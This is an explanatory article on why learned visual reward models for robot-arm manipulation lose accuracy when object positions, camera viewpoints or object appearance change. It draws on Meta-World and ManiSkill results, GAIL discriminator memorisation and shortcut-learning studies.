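# Why vision-based reward models for robot manipulation fail when object positions and viewpoints change

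## What is a vision-based reward model, and how does it differ from a reward computed from the state?

A vision-based reward model is a learned function that takes camera images of a robot at work, often with a written instruction such as "open the drawer", and returns a score for how well the task is going. Engineers use that score to train the robot by reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions and gradually favours those that earned high scores. The alternative is to compute the score from the state, meaning the physical facts of the scene, such as the coordinates of the gripper and the objects. A simulator stores these coordinates, but camera images don't include them.

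Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Pixels* that recent visual reward models tend to memorise the pixel distributions of their training data and fail outside those conditions, for example when an object or the camera has moved. Memorisation is one of several possible explanations. To distinguish between them, we need to know what each kind of reward takes as input and what its designers trained it to output.

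### Reinforcement learning for a robot arm

At every time step the robot's policy, usually a neural network, receives an observation and chooses an action. In Meta-World, a widely used set of simulated arm tasks, an action consists of four numbers: three move the robot's hand through space and one controls the gripper fingers. The scene then passes into a new state and the robot receives a reward, r. Training adjusts the policy so as to maximise the expected value of the discounted sum

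G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, the value that Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) used in *Meta-World*, a reward 100 steps away carries about 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

The observation is whatever the policy receives, which may be the full state, a camera image or both. The reward can be computed from a different input. *Video-Language Critic* (Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues, 2024) trained policies that received the full state, while the reward model received video. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave its policies only 64-by-64-pixel images. So when a robot trained with a visual reward fails after someone moves the camera, the cause may be the reward, the way the policy interprets images, or both.

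Rewards also differ in how often they give useful feedback. A sparse reward is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. It is easy to specify, but a policy that starts with near-random motions may never complete the task by chance, and it receives 0 whether it nearly succeeds or moves aimlessly. A dense reward gives graded feedback at every step, which speeds up learning when the grading is good.

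A graded reward can keep a robot from finishing its task. Xu and colleagues describe a robot that has to place an object at a target and earns reward for being near it, so it may hover beside the target indefinitely. The standard remedy is potential-based reward shaping. The designer picks a function φ that rates how promising a state is, and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the sparse reward for each move from state s to state s′. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted sum of the added terms reduces to γᴺφ(s_N) − φ(s₀). Hovering therefore earns no accumulating bonus, and the policy that was best under the sparse reward remains best.

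### A reward computed from coordinates

Suppose the task is to reach for a cube and lift it. Let h be the position of the gripper, o the position of the cube, o_z the cube's height and z₀ its height while it rests on the table. A simple dense reward is

r = −‖h − o‖ + c(o_z − z₀)

where ‖h − o‖ is the straight-line distance in metres and c is a weight that the designer chooses. Take c = 10. A gripper 30 cm from the resting cube earns −0.30. At the cube it earns 0, and once it has raised the cube by 10 cm it earns 1. The formula needs three coordinates for the gripper, three for the cube, and the resting height. It needs no camera, and neither the colour of the cube nor the lighting of the room can alter its value.

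Practical rewards follow the same pattern with more conditions. In Meta-World's pick-and-place task, as Yu and colleagues define it, every condition compares stored numbers. The reward is 10 once the object is within 5 cm of its goal. Until then, it combines a term for closing the gripper around the object with a term for bringing the object towards the goal. A further bonus applies only when the object is within 2 cm of the gripper, the gripper-finger reading is positive, and the object's height exceeds 1 cm.

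A reward computed from exact coordinates can still be poor, because someone has to write the formula. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found that the Meta-World benchmark had two sets of dense rewards, and that researchers had unknowingly compared results across them in published studies. On pick-and-place, the older reward climbs to about 1,200 and the newer one to 10. When McLean and colleagues trained one algorithm on ten tasks at once, it succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time with the older set and 84.9 per cent with the newer. A comparison between a learned reward and "the state-based reward" therefore applies only to the particular hand-written formula used.

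### Where the state is available

Meta-World contains 50 tasks for a simulated Sawyer arm, such as opening a door, closing a drawer and pushing a coffee mug, and it varies the positions of objects and goals within each task. Its state observation is a list of 39 numbers. According to McLean and colleagues, the first 18 are three coordinates for the robot's hand, one number for how far the gripper is open, and seven numbers for each of up to two objects (three for position and four for orientation). The next 18 are the same measurements from the previous time step, and the last three are the coordinates of the goal.

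ManiSkill is a newer family of simulated manipulation tasks. *Demonstrating GPU Parallelized Robot Simulation and Rendering for Generalizable Embodied AI* (Tao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) presents its third version, which runs many scenes in parallel on a graphics processor and covers twelve categories of task, from table-top manipulation to humanoids. This version renders colour, depth and object outlines from simulated cameras, and can give each parallel scene its own camera pose and surface textures.

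Both benchmarks expose the state. A researcher can therefore record one execution, compute a reward from its coordinates, feed its rendered images to a learned model, and compare the two rewards. The researcher can also move the camera while keeping every object exactly in place, which is hard to do in a laboratory.

On a real robot, joint sensors give the position of the gripper, but no comparable sensor gives the position of the cube. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge state access practical in simulators and specially instrumented workspaces but often unrealistic elsewhere, because the relevant variables are noisy, incomplete or missing. Language models can now write reward programs from a description of the task, but Xu and colleagues point out that these programs generally still need the objects' true poses. According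 to Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) in *RoboReward*, the remaining options are labeling each episode by hand or hand-writing reward functions, which take long trial and error to tune and break easily. A camera is cheap and already there, which explains much of the interest in rewards that need only images.

### What visual reward models learn to output

Visual rewards go by many names, and the clearest way to sort them is by the quantity that training teaches them to produce.

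Some vision-based reward models measure the similarity between an image and a text. In *LIV*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) train one network to turn images into vectors and another to do the same for text. They score a camera frame by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the vector of either the instruction or a picture of the goal. They pre-trained the model on about 90,000 video segments of people working in kitchens, none of which included robots.

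Video-Language Critic scores the whole video up to the present moment against a caption. Alakuijala and colleagues train it to match a video to its own caption better than to the captions of other videos. They also penalize any drop in the score from one frame to the next within a successful video, with a penalty equal to the size of the drop.

Progress models output the fraction of a task that has been completed. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) labels frame t of a successful T-frame demonstration with t/T, so frame 25 of 100 gets 0.25. It labels every frame 0 when the instruction is for a different task. It also simulates failures by playing a demonstration forward and then backward. If a clip of the same 100-frame demonstration runs to frame 60 and then rewinds to frame 40, its labels rise to 0.60 and then fall to 0.40.

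Another family of reward models scores a video by how predictable it is to a model trained only on expert videos. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji et al., 2023) introduced VIPER, which rewards the robot with the logarithm of the probability that such a model assigns to the next frame. *Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2023) instead generates several candidate next frames from recent ones and gives a high reward when the candidates resemble one another. This is based on the observation that the model's predictions vary less after expert behaviour than after random behaviour.

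Discriminators are classifiers trained alongside the robot to distinguish expert recordings from the robot's own attempts. The robot earns reward for attempts that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Escontrela and colleagues note that such classifiers often rely on features unrelated to the task.

The most recent family is general-purpose models, each a large vision-language model trained further on robot data so that it can score many tasks and robots. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about four billion parameters on over a million recordings from 21 types of robot. It outputs progress and success for each frame and, given two videos, a preference for one of them. The RoboReward models of Lee and colleagues, with four and eight billion parameters, give a whole episode a single score from 1 to 5.

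These outputs differ in both range and meaning. A cosine lies between −1 and 1 and a progress estimate between 0 and 1, but Video-Language Critic's score can take any value, so Alakuijala and colleagues have to rescale it before a policy can learn from it. Li and colleagues observe that a likelihood measures how well a frame agrees with expert footage, not whether the robot has just got closer to finishing. This difference caused a problem for Escontrela and colleagues in one set of tasks. The expert's arm barely moved between consecutive frames, so their model came to assign high likelihood to a still arm, and the trained policies rarely moved. Using only every fourth frame helped.

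Most of these systems use more than images during training. Video-Language Critic, ReWiND and Diffusion Reward all add their learned score to a sparse success signal, which a human supervisor supplied in the ReWiND experiments. VIPER is an exception because its policies learn without any task reward, although many of its expert videos came from agents trained on the state and on task rewards. The success signal can correct some of the learned score's errors, so a policy's success under a visual reward is weaker evidence of the quality of the function that maps images to scores than it may seem.

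None of the training targets contains coordinates. Progress labels come from elapsed time, similarity scores from captions, and likelihoods from the next frame. If a visual reward responds to the distance between the gripper and the cube, the network has learned to infer something equivalent to that distance from pixels, even though the labels don't include it.

### From positions to pixels

How hard that is depends on what a camera does to positions. In the standard pinhole model, a point that lies a distance X to the side of the camera's line of sight and a depth Z in front of the lens appears at the horizontal pixel position

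u = fX/Z

counted from the centre of the image. Here f is the focal length expressed in pixels, and the vertical position follows the same rule, with height in place of X.

Take f = 500 pixels and a cube 1 m away, straight ahead, so that u = 0. Slide the cube 10 cm to the right and its image moves to 500 × 0.10 / 1 = 50 pixels, about 8 per cent of the width of an image 640 pixels wide. Now suppose the gripper hovers 5 cm to the right of the cube, at the same depth, and moves along with it. Before the move the cube is at pixel 0 and the gripper at pixel 25; afterwards they are at 50 and 75. The distance term of the state-based reward is −0.05 in both cases. It has to be, since adding the same displacement d to both positions leaves their difference alone:

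‖(h + d) − (o + d)‖ = ‖h − o‖

A visual reward's formula does not guarantee this. Once the cube moves, the pixels that showed it show bare table, and a network that has learned to give high scores when a cube is at the centre of the image will return a different score.

The gap between cube and gripper stayed at 25 pixels after the move, and a network could in principle learn to rely on it, but the gap also depends on depth. If both objects move back to a depth of 2 m, it shrinks to 12.5 pixels, although they are still 5 cm apart. If the camera slides 10 cm to the left, everything at a depth of 1 m shifts by 50 pixels and a wall at 2 m by only 25, so the objects shift relative to the wall in the image even though nothing in the room has moved. The state-based reward stays the same in all these cases.

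Low resolution adds to the difficulty. VIPER's video model works on images of 64 by 64 pixels. Shrinking a square image from 640 pixels across to 64 reduces the focal length in the example from 500 pixels to 50. Meta-World gives its grasping bonus only when the gripper is within 2 cm of the object, a distance that spans one pixel in the smaller image at a depth of 1 m.

The image loses some of the information because the projection formula keeps only the ratio of X to Z, so points at different depths can land on the same pixel. With f = 500, a gripper 10 cm to the side at a depth of 1 m appears at pixel 50. A cube 11 cm to the side at a depth of 1.1 m also appears at pixel 50, since 500 × 0.11 / 1.1 = 50. If the two are at matching heights in the image, the gripper seems to be touching the cube, while the state-based reward is computed from the actual gap of about 10 cm.

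A single image contains other clues to depth, such as shadows, apparent size and which object hides the other, but they help only to the extent that the scene resembles the training data. A cube 5 cm wide at 1 m covers 25 pixels, but so does a cube 5.5 cm wide at 1.1 m, so a model trained on the smaller cube may misjudge the larger one's distance as 1 m. A second camera or a depth sensor can supply the missing depth. Without one, two different states can produce the same image, and a reward model that receives only that image must give both the same score, however much training data it had.

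## How can a model fit its demonstrations without learning the task?

A reward model's score should follow the state of the object, but the training loss only measures how well the score matches the labels on the recorded frames. ReWiND's loss, for instance, sums the squared difference between predicted progress and t/T over the frames of each demonstration. Any function that returns t/T on those frames brings this part of the loss to zero, whatever it returns on other frames.

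Many functions can fit a few successful demonstrations filmed from one fixed camera, because several quantities change together. As the clip advances, the arm moves from its starting pose to its final one, the gripper crosses the image, and the object approaches its goal. If these changes happen at about the same pace in every demonstration, a network can predict the progress labels about equally well from any of them. A cue that predicts the training labels but is not what makes the task succeed is called a shortcut. Whether a network learns a shortcut depends on factors other than the labels, such as its architecture, its pre-training and which pattern is easiest to learn.

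### Three rules that fit one demonstration

An example with invented numbers shows how far such rules can diverge. A robot has to bring its gripper to a cube. The camera is the one from the earlier example, with a focal length of 500 pixels and everything at a depth of 1 m, so 50 pixels correspond to 10 cm. The gripper starts at pixel column −100, counted from the centre of the image, moves right by 2 pixels per frame, and reaches the cube at column 100 in frame 100. The progress label of frame t is t/100. Write u for the gripper's column, u₀ for its starting column and c for the cube's column. Three rules then fit every label exactly:

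- Clock: t/100
- Gripper column: (u + 100)/200
- Gap closed: 1 − |c − u| / |c − u₀|

In frame 50, for example, the gripper is at column 0 and each rule gives 0.5. Now someone moves the cube 20 cm left, to column 0.

| Rule | Cube moved; gripper stops at the cube in frame 50 | Cube moved; gripper carries on to the old spot, frame 100 | Cube not moved; gripper never moves, frame 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
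| Clock | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gripper column | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Gap closed | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

When the cube has moved, the gripper-column rule gives a successful reach only half the full score, and gives the full score to a gripper that passed the cube and stopped 20 cm beyond it. The rule is a short formula, not a memorised set of demonstrations, and it would also fit a thousand new demonstrations if the cube stayed in its original place.

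Process alignment, a common test, misses this error. It is the rank correlation between predicted reward and elapsed time within a successful execution, so it equals 1 whenever the predicted reward rises from each frame to the next. The gripper-column rule's predicted reward rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 on the way to the moved cube, so its process alignment is 1. Reward rank can reveal the error because it compares a model's ordering of whole executions with the ordering given by a reference reward, and the rule ranks the overshoot above the success.

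A second demonstration, with the cube at column 0, would rule out the gripper-column formula, because column 0 would need the label 0.5 in one clip and 1.0 in the other. But if the designer samples the same number of frames from every clip, a formula based on a frame's place in the sample still fits both. A large network can also recognise each demonstration by its layout and apply a separate rule to each, which is memorisation in the strict sense. These rules fit the training labels perfectly but give no basis for labelling frames from a new layout.

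Xu and colleagues measured how much the spread of positions in the demonstrations matters. Their method, FLORA, tracks points on the gripper and the objects, and a language model writes a short program that turns the tracked positions into a progress score. On a lever-pulling task, they supplied five demonstrations that covered either the full range of positions or about an eighth of it. In tests without a shift, FLORA's reward rank was similar for both sets, at 0.88 with full coverage and 0.89 with an eighth. In tests with shifted positions, it was 0.92 with full coverage but 0.17 with an eighth.

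### A discriminator that memorised 100 block layouts

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, gave the most direct demonstration that a visual reward can memorise its training examples. They studied generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a method from 2016 in which the reward comes from a discriminator. The discriminator D takes camera images s and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that they come from an expert's demonstration. Its training maximises

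E_expert[log D(s)] + E_robot[log(1 − D(s))]

where the first average runs over the expert's images and the second over the robot's own. The robot's reward is −log(1 − D(s)). Images with D = 0.9 earn 2.30, those with D = 0.5 earn 0.69, and those with D = 0.01 earn only 0.01.

Early in training, the expert lifts the block and the robot does not, so the block's height separates the expert's images from the robot's. As the robot improves, height becomes less informative, but the discriminator is still trained to separate the two sets, so it comes to depend on differences unrelated to the task. Once it can recognise all the robot's images by such a difference, its output D stays near 0 whatever the robot does. The reward is then almost zero everywhere, and the policy has nothing to learn from.

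The experiments used simulated arms and 100 human demonstrations per task. In the basic task, a Sawyer arm lifts a red block. Żołna and colleagues also tested a version with a blue and a green block that play no part in the task. Behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions without any reward, did about equally well in both versions, so the extra blocks had not made lifting itself harder. But all the GAIL variants in the main comparison did worse when the extra blocks were present.

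The strongest of these variants was GAIL with early stopping. It restarts an episode when the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps, which keeps most successful images out of the robot's set. Even this variant failed with the extra blocks. The blocks start in different places in each episode, so 100 demonstrations contain 100 starting layouts, which the robot's own episodes hardly ever repeat. Żołna and colleagues found that the discriminators reached perfect accuracy by memorising all 100 layouts.

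A control experiment tested this explanation by starting the robot's training episodes from the layouts in the demonstrations, so that layout no longer distinguished the robot's images from the demonstration images. GAIL with early stopping then performed much better, even though the evaluation episodes did not reuse those layouts. This is strong evidence because only the starting positions in training had changed.

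They also recorded 25 extra demonstrations and kept them out of training. As training went on, the discriminator's output, D, approached 1 on the original demonstrations but fell below 0.5 on the new ones, so it classified those human demonstrations as the robot's attempts. This happened even though the camera angle was unchanged and the new block positions came from the same range as before.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the expert's robot a gripper of a different colour, and GAIL with early stopping again got worse. Here the discriminator did not need to memorise individual examples, because the gripper had the same colour in every demonstration. A test on held-out demonstrations can reveal memorised layouts, but it would not reveal reliance on gripper colour, because those demonstrations would show the same gripper.

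### Why ordinary regularisation was not enough

The usual remedy for memorisation is regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting fine detail. Here the reward needs that same detail, because the discriminator has to use the red block's position to judge whether the gripper has lifted it. A general penalty on using block positions would affect all three blocks alike. Żołna and colleagues add that an irrelevant cue is often easier to use than the relevant one, in which case stronger regularisation makes the problem worse. They tried spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input. It helped slightly, but the discriminator still failed when there were extra blocks.

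Data augmentation changes the training images at random. The researchers varied brightness, contrast and saturation, cropped and rotated the images, added noise, and sometimes left out the images from one camera. The table gives the approximate best reward in the first 12 hours of training, out of a maximum of 200. TRAIL is the researchers' own method, named after the paper's title.

| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
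|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lift | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift with extra blocks | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lift with extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

Augmentation did little to help GAIL once the extra blocks were present. This is unsurprising, because a darker or slightly rotated image still shows the same arrangement of blocks.

In a partial exception reported in the paper's supplement, a very small discriminator with early stopping did better than behaviour cloning on the cluttered task. It took its features from a fixed, randomly initialised network. Limiting what the discriminator could represent evidently made layouts harder to memorise. The discriminator still performed worse than TRAIL and, according to Żołna and colleagues, still used irrelevant cues.

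TRAIL adds information about which differences are irrelevant. The designer picks two constraining sets, one of expert images and one of robot images, that only irrelevant features can tell apart. Żołna and colleagues used the first 10 frames of every episode, when neither the expert nor the robot has done much yet. On each training batch, the discriminator maximises

G(expert, robot) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] · G(early expert, early robot)

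where G is the GAIL objective from above, computed on the batch. The bracket equals 1 when the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly, and 0 otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it correctly classifies 9 of 10 early expert frames and 8 of 10 early robot frames. Its accuracy is 0.85, so the second term switches on and training pushes it to get those frames wrong. The term switches off again when accuracy drops below one half.

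The layout of the blocks is visible from the first frame, so this procedure makes the discriminator unlearn it. A lifted block does not appear in the early frames, so the discriminator can keep using height. With the extra blocks, TRAIL did better than the human demonstrators and scored the training demonstrations and the 25 held-out ones similarly. The method was not sensitive to the number of early frames up to about 20, and images from a random policy worked as well. It requires knowing which images carry no information about the task, and it also needed augmentation, as the table shows.

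Żołna and colleagues also tested a reward based only on the shortcut, giving every expert frame a reward of 1 and every robot frame a reward of 0. Policies trained on it still earned about half of TRAIL's reward on the basic lift, but less than 5 out of 200 with the extra blocks. They could partly succeed because the robot's training data included the expert's recordings, so a policy could learn to steer towards them. Some progress on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that a policy's reward responds to the task.

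Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, tried to avoid hand-picking frames. They penalise a discriminator when rescaling its output would lower its loss. The penalty is meant to favour features whose relation to the label holds across different sources of data. On a simulated four-legged walker, it raised GAIL's average return from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304, although results varied widely between runs. Results on a two-dimensional navigation task were mixed, and plain GAIL beat every penalised version when the discriminator was updated twice per round. They did not test the method on manipulation.

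These findings do not necessarily apply to progress models. A GAIL discriminator learns from labels that record whether an image came from the demonstrations or the robot, and it comes to rely on irrelevant cues as the robot improves. A progress model usually trains once, on fixed recordings, and its labels do not record who produced a clip, but they do allow a different shortcut.

### Time as a shortcut

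Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AnyviewMeter* that when progress labels come from elapsed time, a model can fit them using only each frame's place in the sequence. The model still needs some information about order to distinguish pulling from pushing. Most of these models use transformers, a type of network that usually gets this information from positional embeddings, vectors that encode each frame's place in the sequence. In ReWiND, Zhang and colleagues attach a positional embedding to the first frame only, so that the network cannot infer progress from the embeddings alone.

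ReWiND's rewound videos discourage the same shortcut. The clip described earlier runs to frame 60 and then rewinds to frame 40. At position 70, it shows frame 50 and has the label 0.50, but an ordinary clip has the label 0.70 at that position, so no rule based on position alone can fit both.

Zhang and colleagues tested the two measures on Meta-World tasks that the model had not trained on, checking whether it ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts in the right order. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for the full model, 0.56 without rewound videos and 0.71 with positional embeddings on every frame. But embeddings on every frame raised process alignment on successful demonstrations from 0.79 to 0.85. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this version had learned to predict rising rewards regardless of the input, which a test on successful demonstrations alone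 cannot detect.

Rewinding leaves other shortcuts intact. Frame 50 shows the gripper in the same place whether the clip runs forwards or backwards, and its label is 0.50 both times. The gripper-column rule from the invented example therefore fits every rewound clip perfectly. Reordering frames can only remove cues that depend on order, but the arm's pose and its place in the image are visible in every frame.

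Li and colleagues looked for temporal shortcuts by scrambling videos of successful executions and measuring how the reward changed. They compared ReWiND with their own model, DiTaR, which rewards the robot as its motion gets closer to learned task dynamics. When they shuffled frames locally, ReWiND's reward changed by 0.1 per cent in Meta-World and 0.2 per cent on real-world videos, while DiTaR's fell by 22.2 and 3.2 per cent respectively. When they shuffled chunks of video, ReWiND's reward fell by 15.9 per cent in Meta-World but rose by 19.1 per cent on real-world videos.

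Li and colleagues treat a larger drop as better because it indicates sensitivity to the order of events. But the near-zero changes under local shuffling do not prove that ReWiND relies on a clock. A perfect reward that read the object's distance to its goal from each frame would also keep the same average, since shuffling only rearranges the frames. Shuffling chunks did change ReWiND's average, which would not happen with either a pure clock or a pure frame-by-frame reading, so ReWiND must combine information across frames in some other way. On real-world videos, it gave more reward to scrambled executions than to intact ones.

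Playing a clip backwards is a sharper test, because a model that tracks only elapsed time should then report rising progress, while one that reads the scene should report falling progress. Tu and colleagues ran this test on three tasks with a real Franka arm: placing a cup on a plate, picking up a cup, and stacking cups. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of frame pairs the model orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. On a reversed clip, a model that tracked only elapsed time would score close to −1, and one that read the scene perfectly would score close to 1. ROBOMETER, the general-purpose model of Liang and colleagues, scored between 0.32 and 0.53 without fine-tuning. Leaving ties aside, it ordered roughly a quarter to a third of the pairs incorrectly. It therefore mostly followed what the images showed, but far from reliably.

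Tu and colleagues fine-tuned ROBOMETER and AnyviewMeter, a version that also receives the geometry of the cameras, on the three tasks. To block the clock shortcut, they reversed training clips with a probability of one half. After this training, ROBOMETER scored 0.85 to 0.89 on reversed clips and AnyviewMeter scored 0.90 to 0.93. These scores are evidence that such training works, but the study did not include a model fine-tuned only on forward clips, so it is unknown how one would have done. The arm's pose also remains a valid cue in a reversed clip, as it does in a rewound one.

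The largest measured effect of a temporal shortcut comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnValue*. Their model receives eight frames and predicts how many seconds remain until the task is complete. They identify three ways in which it could do this without interpreting each image, and block each during training:

- The order of the frames gives away which are closer to completion. Half of the training sequences therefore present the frames in random order, and the rest move mostly forwards with occasional steps back.
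- Evenly spaced frames make the answers predictable. If the frames are 2 seconds apart and one of them is 14 seconds from completion, the next must be 12 seconds away, then 10. The researchers therefore sample frames at irregular times.
- The model can extrapolate from its own earlier estimates. A restriction on the transformer's attention prevents the part of the network that estimates one frame's value from using the estimates for other frames.

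Huang and colleagues then removed these measures one at a time and tested each version on 976 executions from six datasets outside the training data. They again used Kendall's τ, this time to compare each version's ranking of failed, suboptimal and successful executions with human-readable quality labels. The full model averaged 0.704. The average fell to 0.611 without the attention restriction, 0.207 with evenly spaced frames, and 0.159 without shuffling, which is little better than a random order. On one dataset, the version without shuffling did slightly worse than random.

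All these versions used the same videos and time labels, so the quantity of data cannot explain the difference. Even with more than 7,000 hours of video, the model learned the shortcut when the frames always came in order. Results on individual datasets are noisier than the averages; for example, removing the attention restriction slightly improved the score on one dataset. But ordered or evenly spaced frames lowered scores by far more than such variations.

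### Overfitting without pixels

Xu and colleagues use the term "visual overfitting" for a score's dependence on how its training images look. One of their experiments shows that a model can overfit its demonstrations even without any pixels as input.

FLORA's program receives tracked three-dimensional points expressed relative to the objects, so its input contains no colour, texture or background. Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a transformer, keeping the same motion input, five successful demonstrations per task and training objective. They tested both versions on eight Meta-World tasks. To measure reward rank, they mixed ten successful executions of each task with ten partial successes and ten random executions, and used the order given by Meta-World's state-based reward as the reference.

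| Version | Process alignment | Reward rank | Process alignment, shifted positions | Reward rank, shifted positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORA's program | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Transformer | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.52 |

The transformer tracked progress through successful executions almost perfectly, and better than the program did, even when object positions had shifted. But it was much worse than the program at ranking failures below successes, so choosing between the two by process alignment would have selected the worse reward.

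The likely reason is again that the demonstrations don't fully determine the reward. In five successful executions, almost any quantity that grows with time fits the objective, including the distance the gripper has travelled, which also grows when the gripper misses its target. The program, by contrast, can contain explicit stages and thresholds, such as requiring the gripper to be close to the lever before any movement of the lever counts. The demonstrations contained no failures from which the transformer could have learned such a condition.

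Xu and colleagues conclude that the symbolic program is the decisive factor in preventing memorisation and is necessary for reliable generalisation. Their results support this better for recognising failures than for handling moved objects. On unshifted tasks, the best image-based model they tested had a reward rank of 0.53. A transformer that used motion instead of images scored 0.60, and replacing the transformer with a program raised the score to 0.80. On shifted positions, the scores were 0.40, 0.52 and 0.57, so most of the gain there came with the change of input. The comparison is rough because the image-based models also differ from the transformer in their training data and objectives.

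## How much accuracy is lost when the object's position, the viewpoint or the object changes?

The comparison between FLORA's program and a transformer covered only moved objects. In the same study, Xu and colleagues also turned the camera and changed the objects' appearance, and they tested FLORA and four image-based reward models under all three shifts. They then repeated part of the comparison on a real robot. Every model that worked before a shift got worse after it, including FLORA, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the measure used.

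### Three measures of a reward model

Process alignment uses only successful executions, while reward rank also uses failed ones. Xu and colleagues add a third measure, reward difference, which is the average gap between a model's scores for successful and failed executions.

Process alignment and reward rank are both Spearman correlations. To calculate reward rank, order the n executions once by the model's reward and once by the reference reward, and take the difference d between the two ranks of each execution. If there are no ties, the correlation is

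ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

It equals 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and it lies near 0 when the orders have nothing to do with each other. Here is an example with invented ranks for six executions, where rank 6 is the best:

| Execution | Rank by reference | Rank by model | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random motion A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random motion B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Partial success A | 3 | 5 | 4 |
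| Partial success B | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Success A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Success B | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences sum to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/210 = 0.54. This model scores both near misses above both successes, so reinforcement learning on its scores would favour stopping short of the goal. The correlation is still fairly high because the model scores the random motion lowest.

The test sets held ten successes, ten partial successes and ten random runs per task. Suppose the reference ranks every success above every partial success, and every partial success above every random run. A model that ranks the three groups correctly but orders the runs within each group at random scores 0.89 on average. A model that ranks the random runs lowest but doesn't distinguish successes from partial successes scores 0.67.

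The reference is Meta-World's dense reward. According to McLean and colleagues, each reward in the newer of the benchmark's two sets combines geometric conditions, often functions of the difference between two coordinates. Each condition yields a value between 0 and 1, reaching 1 once the scene satisfies it. Such a reward also ranks the ten successes, although all ten completed the task. FLORA's program also consists of geometric conditions, so it may match these fine distinctions more easily than a network that learned to predict elapsed time. Separate figures for agreement within and between the three groups would show how much this matters.

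Another weakness of reward difference is that it depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the difference without changing the order. Since the models' outputs have different ranges, it is safer to compare each model's difference after the shift with its own difference before the shift than with another model's.

### Eight simulated tasks

Four of the eight Meta-World tasks were simple and had been used in earlier work on reward models. The other four have several stages and are among the hardest in the benchmark. For each task, a scripted controller produced five demonstrations. The ten successful test executions came from new random seeds, so even the unshifted test used arrangements absent from training. Xu and colleagues produced the partial successes by adding noise to the scripted controller.

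They then built new test sets for each shift:

- **Position:** the object and the gripper start 40 cm away from their usual places. For the camera in the earlier examples, a sideways move of that size at a depth of 1 m covers 200 pixels, almost a third of the image's width.
- **Viewpoint:** the camera turns by 30 degrees.
- **Object:** the task's objects change in colour and size.

In every case the gripper and the objects stayed visible.

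The image-based models were LIV, LIV fine-tuned on the five demonstrations (LIV-FT), Video-Language Critic (VLC), and a version of ReWiND labelled ReWiND-CT. Xu and colleagues trained VLC on the demonstrations alone, and ReWiND-CT on the demonstrations and Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot recordings from many laboratories. The table gives averages over the eight tasks.

| Measure | Condition | LIV | LIV-FT | VLC | ReWiND-CT | FLORA |
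|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process alignment | No shift | −0.13 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| | Position | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| | Viewpoint | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| | Object | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Reward rank | No shift | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| | Position | −0.08 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| | Viewpoint | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
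| | Object | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Reward difference | No shift | −0.01 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| | Position | −0.01 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| | Viewpoint | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| | Object | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

The loss is clearest in process alignment. ReWiND-CT's falls from 0.89 to 0.61 when the object's position shifts, and by nearly as much when the camera turns or the objects change. LIV-FT and VLC lose between 0.09 and 0.25, depending on the shift. FLORA loses between 0.09 and 0.16 and still scores higher than all the others. The scores from LIV without fine-tuning are almost unrelated to progress in every condition, including before any shift, so there is little accuracy to lose.

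The pattern is different for reward rank. FLORA again has the highest value in every row, but it also falls the most under every shift, by 0.23 for position, 0.13 for viewpoint and 0.27 for the object. ReWiND-CT falls by 0.13, 0.12 and 0.08. LIV-FT falls by 0.03 or 0.04, which may be due to chance. The averages have no error bars, but LIV's reward rank, which is close to zero throughout, still changes by 0.10 between the unshifted test and the viewpoint test, which gives a rough idea of how large chance differences can be.

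These falls mean that FLORA's ranking still depends on position and on the object's colour and size, even though FLORA expresses the scene in relative coordinates. FLORA is not necessarily the least robust model, because a model that starts with a low reward rank has less room to fall.

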